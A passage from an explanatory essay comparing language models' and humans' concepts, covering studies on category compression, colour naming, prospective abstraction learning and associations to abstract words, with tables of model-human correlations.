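| Each animal alone | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 |

The k-means groups easily beat the zoological ones, and so does putting each animal in a group of its own. We learn little about zoologists from this, because k-means chooses groups to minimize distortion in the space it is given, which here is the model's. If we arranged the animals by anatomy instead, with the penguin next to the robin, the zoological groups would win.

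In the experiment, human categories scored worse than the models' clusters for every number of groups the team tried. The paper does not specify which space it used to score the human categories. The old experiments contain ratings but no coordinates, so the distances presumably came from the models' embeddings. If so, the human categories were unlikely to score better. With the same number of groups, they could beat k-means only if their sizes were less equal, which lowers complexity, or if k-means had failed to find the best grouping. In that case, the result shows that human categories don't fit the models' vectors perfectly, which the agreement score of 0.55 had already shown.

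The size of the gap means little either, because it depends on the units of distance. If we divide all the positions in the example by ten, every distortion shrinks by a factor of 100, and putting all six animals in one group becomes the best solution. A fairer comparison would score both sets of categories twice, once in the models' own space and once in a space built from human similarity judgments. If the models' clusters scored better in both, that would be good evidence that they are more efficient.

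The team also claims that models lose useful detail through this compression. If so, models with tighter categories should do worse on some tasks. The paper's only test of this is the comparison with MMLU scores described earlier, which covered 13 models. The lack of correlation there doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because MMLU may not require the lost detail.

### Colour words

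Human categories look much more efficient when the measure accounts for their purpose. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, treat colour words as a code. A speaker names a colour, and a listener has to work out which colour the speaker saw. More words allow greater accuracy but make the code more complex. The Information Bottleneck gives the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. English and the 110 languages of the World Color Survey, a colour-naming dataset, all come close to this limit, although they divide the colours differently.

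So people's categories are not inefficient in general. Both studies draw on the Information Bottleneck, but only the colour study keeps the framework's target, which is what the listener needs to know. *From Tokens to Thoughts* uses distance between vectors instead because its word lists don't include such a target.

Imel and Zaslavsky asked 39 models to name the survey's 330 colours in English, giving them the colours as numbers or, if the model could process images, as coloured squares. Many models used a simpler system than English speakers do. Larger models trained to follow instructions generally came closer to English, though Llama 3.3 did poorly despite its 70 billion parameters. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 came closest.

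A model might name colours well because its training text shows how people name them, so the researchers also used invented words. They showed a model some colours with random labels such as "Feglu" and had it label all 330 colours. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round, and they repeated the process. Any bias the model has towards certain kinds of categories should build up from round to round. Jing Xu and colleagues had run this experiment with people in 2013, and the random labels gradually turned into orderly systems like those of real languages.

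The models' systems also became more efficient, but only Gemini 2.0 produced the full range of systems that people did, from simple to complex. The others drifted towards a few broad categories. This is better evidence than the k-means comparison that some models simplify too much, because people and models did nearly the same task and the researchers scored them in the same way. However, it covers only colour. Gemini 2.0 was also the best of the models at learning from examples in its prompt, so the others' drift may reflect difficulty in keeping track of many labelled examples rather than a bias towards simple concepts.

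### Compressing for future tasks

People may keep detail that they don't need yet because they expect to need it later. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 people who built a series of black-and-white patterns on a small grid. They started with a few basic shapes and operations, such as adding two shapes together or reflecting one. They could save anything they built as a "helper" and use it in later patterns like a basic shape.

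A helper works like a simple concept because it replaces several steps with one and applies in many patterns. The researchers measured how much a set of helpers saves by multiplying each helper's size by the number of solutions it appears in, then adding up the results. Suppose helper A has three parts and has appeared in two solutions, while helper B has four parts and has appeared in one. A has saved 6 and B has saved 4, so a learner who compresses past solutions would keep A. But if B appears in the solutions to the next three patterns and A never appears again, B would have been the better choice, because its total would rise to 16 while A's stayed at 6.

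In the first experiment, each pattern extended an earlier one, so helpers that compressed earlier patterns were also useful for later ones. An algorithm that chose helpers based on past solutions did about as well as people. In the second experiment, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part, and no pattern was an easy extension of another in its group. This time, people saved helpers that compressed the whole series better than the algorithm's did, and nearly as well as the best choice in hindsight. People's helpers also did better than those chosen by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2 ran on a low reasoning setting, so its result is weak evidence of what a stronger model would choose.

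The human result comes from the helpers that participants saved most often. Pooling participants' choices cancels out individual mistakes, so a typical person probably did less well. The researchers showed that compressing past tasks is not enough to explain people's choices. They did not build a model that predicts future tasks, so they have not shown how people anticipate what they will need.

Even so, the experiment weakens the contrast between models that compress and people who keep what is useful. People compress too, but over tasks they have not yet seen, much as Queloz and Beckmann's formula scores a model on future data. A category that looks inefficient for a fixed list of 1,049 words could give a shorter code over a lifetime. Defenders of *From Tokens to Thoughts* could make a stronger case in these terms, but they would need to measure how well each set of categories works on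 new tasks.

### Abstract words

Words such as "justice" don't name an object anyone can point to, so they are a harder test of whether a model can learn human-like concepts from text alone. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated two experiments in which people had listed whatever came to mind for a word. For "art", someone might mention a painting, a feeling of awe, or creativity. The researchers gave the same instructions to 21 models and sorted the answers into types. In the first experiment, the types were the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and purely verbal association.

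They then checked whether models used each type for the same words as people did. If people answered "grief" mostly with emotions and "theory" mostly with verbal associations, a human-like model should do the same. The table gives the average correlation with people for some of the models. Its last column comes from a different task, in which the models rated how strongly a word relates to colour, emotion, morality and 11 other dimensions.

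| Model | Listing, 293 abstract words | Listing, 236 abstract words | Listing, 119 concrete words | Rating, 751 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
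| Estimated human ceiling | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.78–0.89 |

On abstract words, no model's correlation with people exceeded about 0.37 in either experiment, and larger models did no better overall. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched the best score in the first experiment, well ahead of Claude and GPT-5.4. In that experiment, models produced more verbal associations than people did and fewer references to emotions and inner states. They came closer to people on concrete words, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.53.

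The ceiling makes the gap look larger than it is, because it compares the averages of two groups of people, and one person's answers would match a group's average much less closely. The researchers ran each model ten times, but ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times than like ten different people. But answers from different companies' models matched each other more closely than they matched people's answers, so the quirks of individual models cannot explain the whole gap. Another language model did most of the sorting of answers, but sorting errors don't explain the gap either, because the correlations hardly changed when the researchers re-sorted some of the answers by hand.

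The models' ratings captured much more than their free answers did. The best score was 0.76. The paper estimates the human ceiling at about 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, and if the lower figure is right, the best models rate words almost as well as people do. The larger open models did far better than the small ones, mainly because they rated sensory dimensions such as colour and taste more accurately. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these dimensions when asked about them but don't use them as people do when answering freely.

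Listing tasks measure which associations come first. If a model responds to "grief" with "mourning" and a person responds with "crying", both answers are sensible, and the model may still have learned that grieving people cry. Models and people do differ in which associations they list first, and the persistence of this difference in larger models suggests that scale alone won't remove it. But a list of four associations doesn't show that the model has no concept of grief.

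### Different concepts or no concepts

People whose concepts differ from ours still have concepts. In the colour study, the largest OLMo 2 model and a small Qwen model divided up the colours in a way that didn't resemble English but did resemble some of the less widely spoken languages in the survey. If we judged the models only by their match with English, we would count this as a failure, yet nobody would say that speakers of those languages lack colour concepts. Similarly, people blind from birth can have the concept of a banana, although Xu and colleagues point out that their knowledge of colour comes mainly from inference and differs markedly from that of sighted people.

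A close match with human categories isn't enough for a model to have concepts either. Word2Vec matched human typicality judgments better than nearly all the language models did, and sorted the items about as well. But it is only a list of vectors and, like the imaginary bird sorter in the first section, cannot combine its categories with other ideas or draw conclusions from them. Word2Vec therefore has no concepts under the definition adopted earlier, although its categories are more human-like by these measures than those of models that can draw such conclusions.

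To find out whether a model's unusual category is a concept, researchers would have to test whether the model uses it. Suppose a model grouped penguins with seals and whales, as in the invented example. The researchers could tell it that an unknown parasite infects penguins and seals, and ask whether whales or robins are more likely to carry it. They could repeat the question with other invented facts and other animals, and describe the animals without naming them. Living in the sea would have to have no obvious relevance to the facts, since a zoologist would also expect a waterborne parasite to reach the whales first. If the model kept extending the facts to other sea animals, it would be using its own category to reason about new cases, even if that category cut across *bird*.
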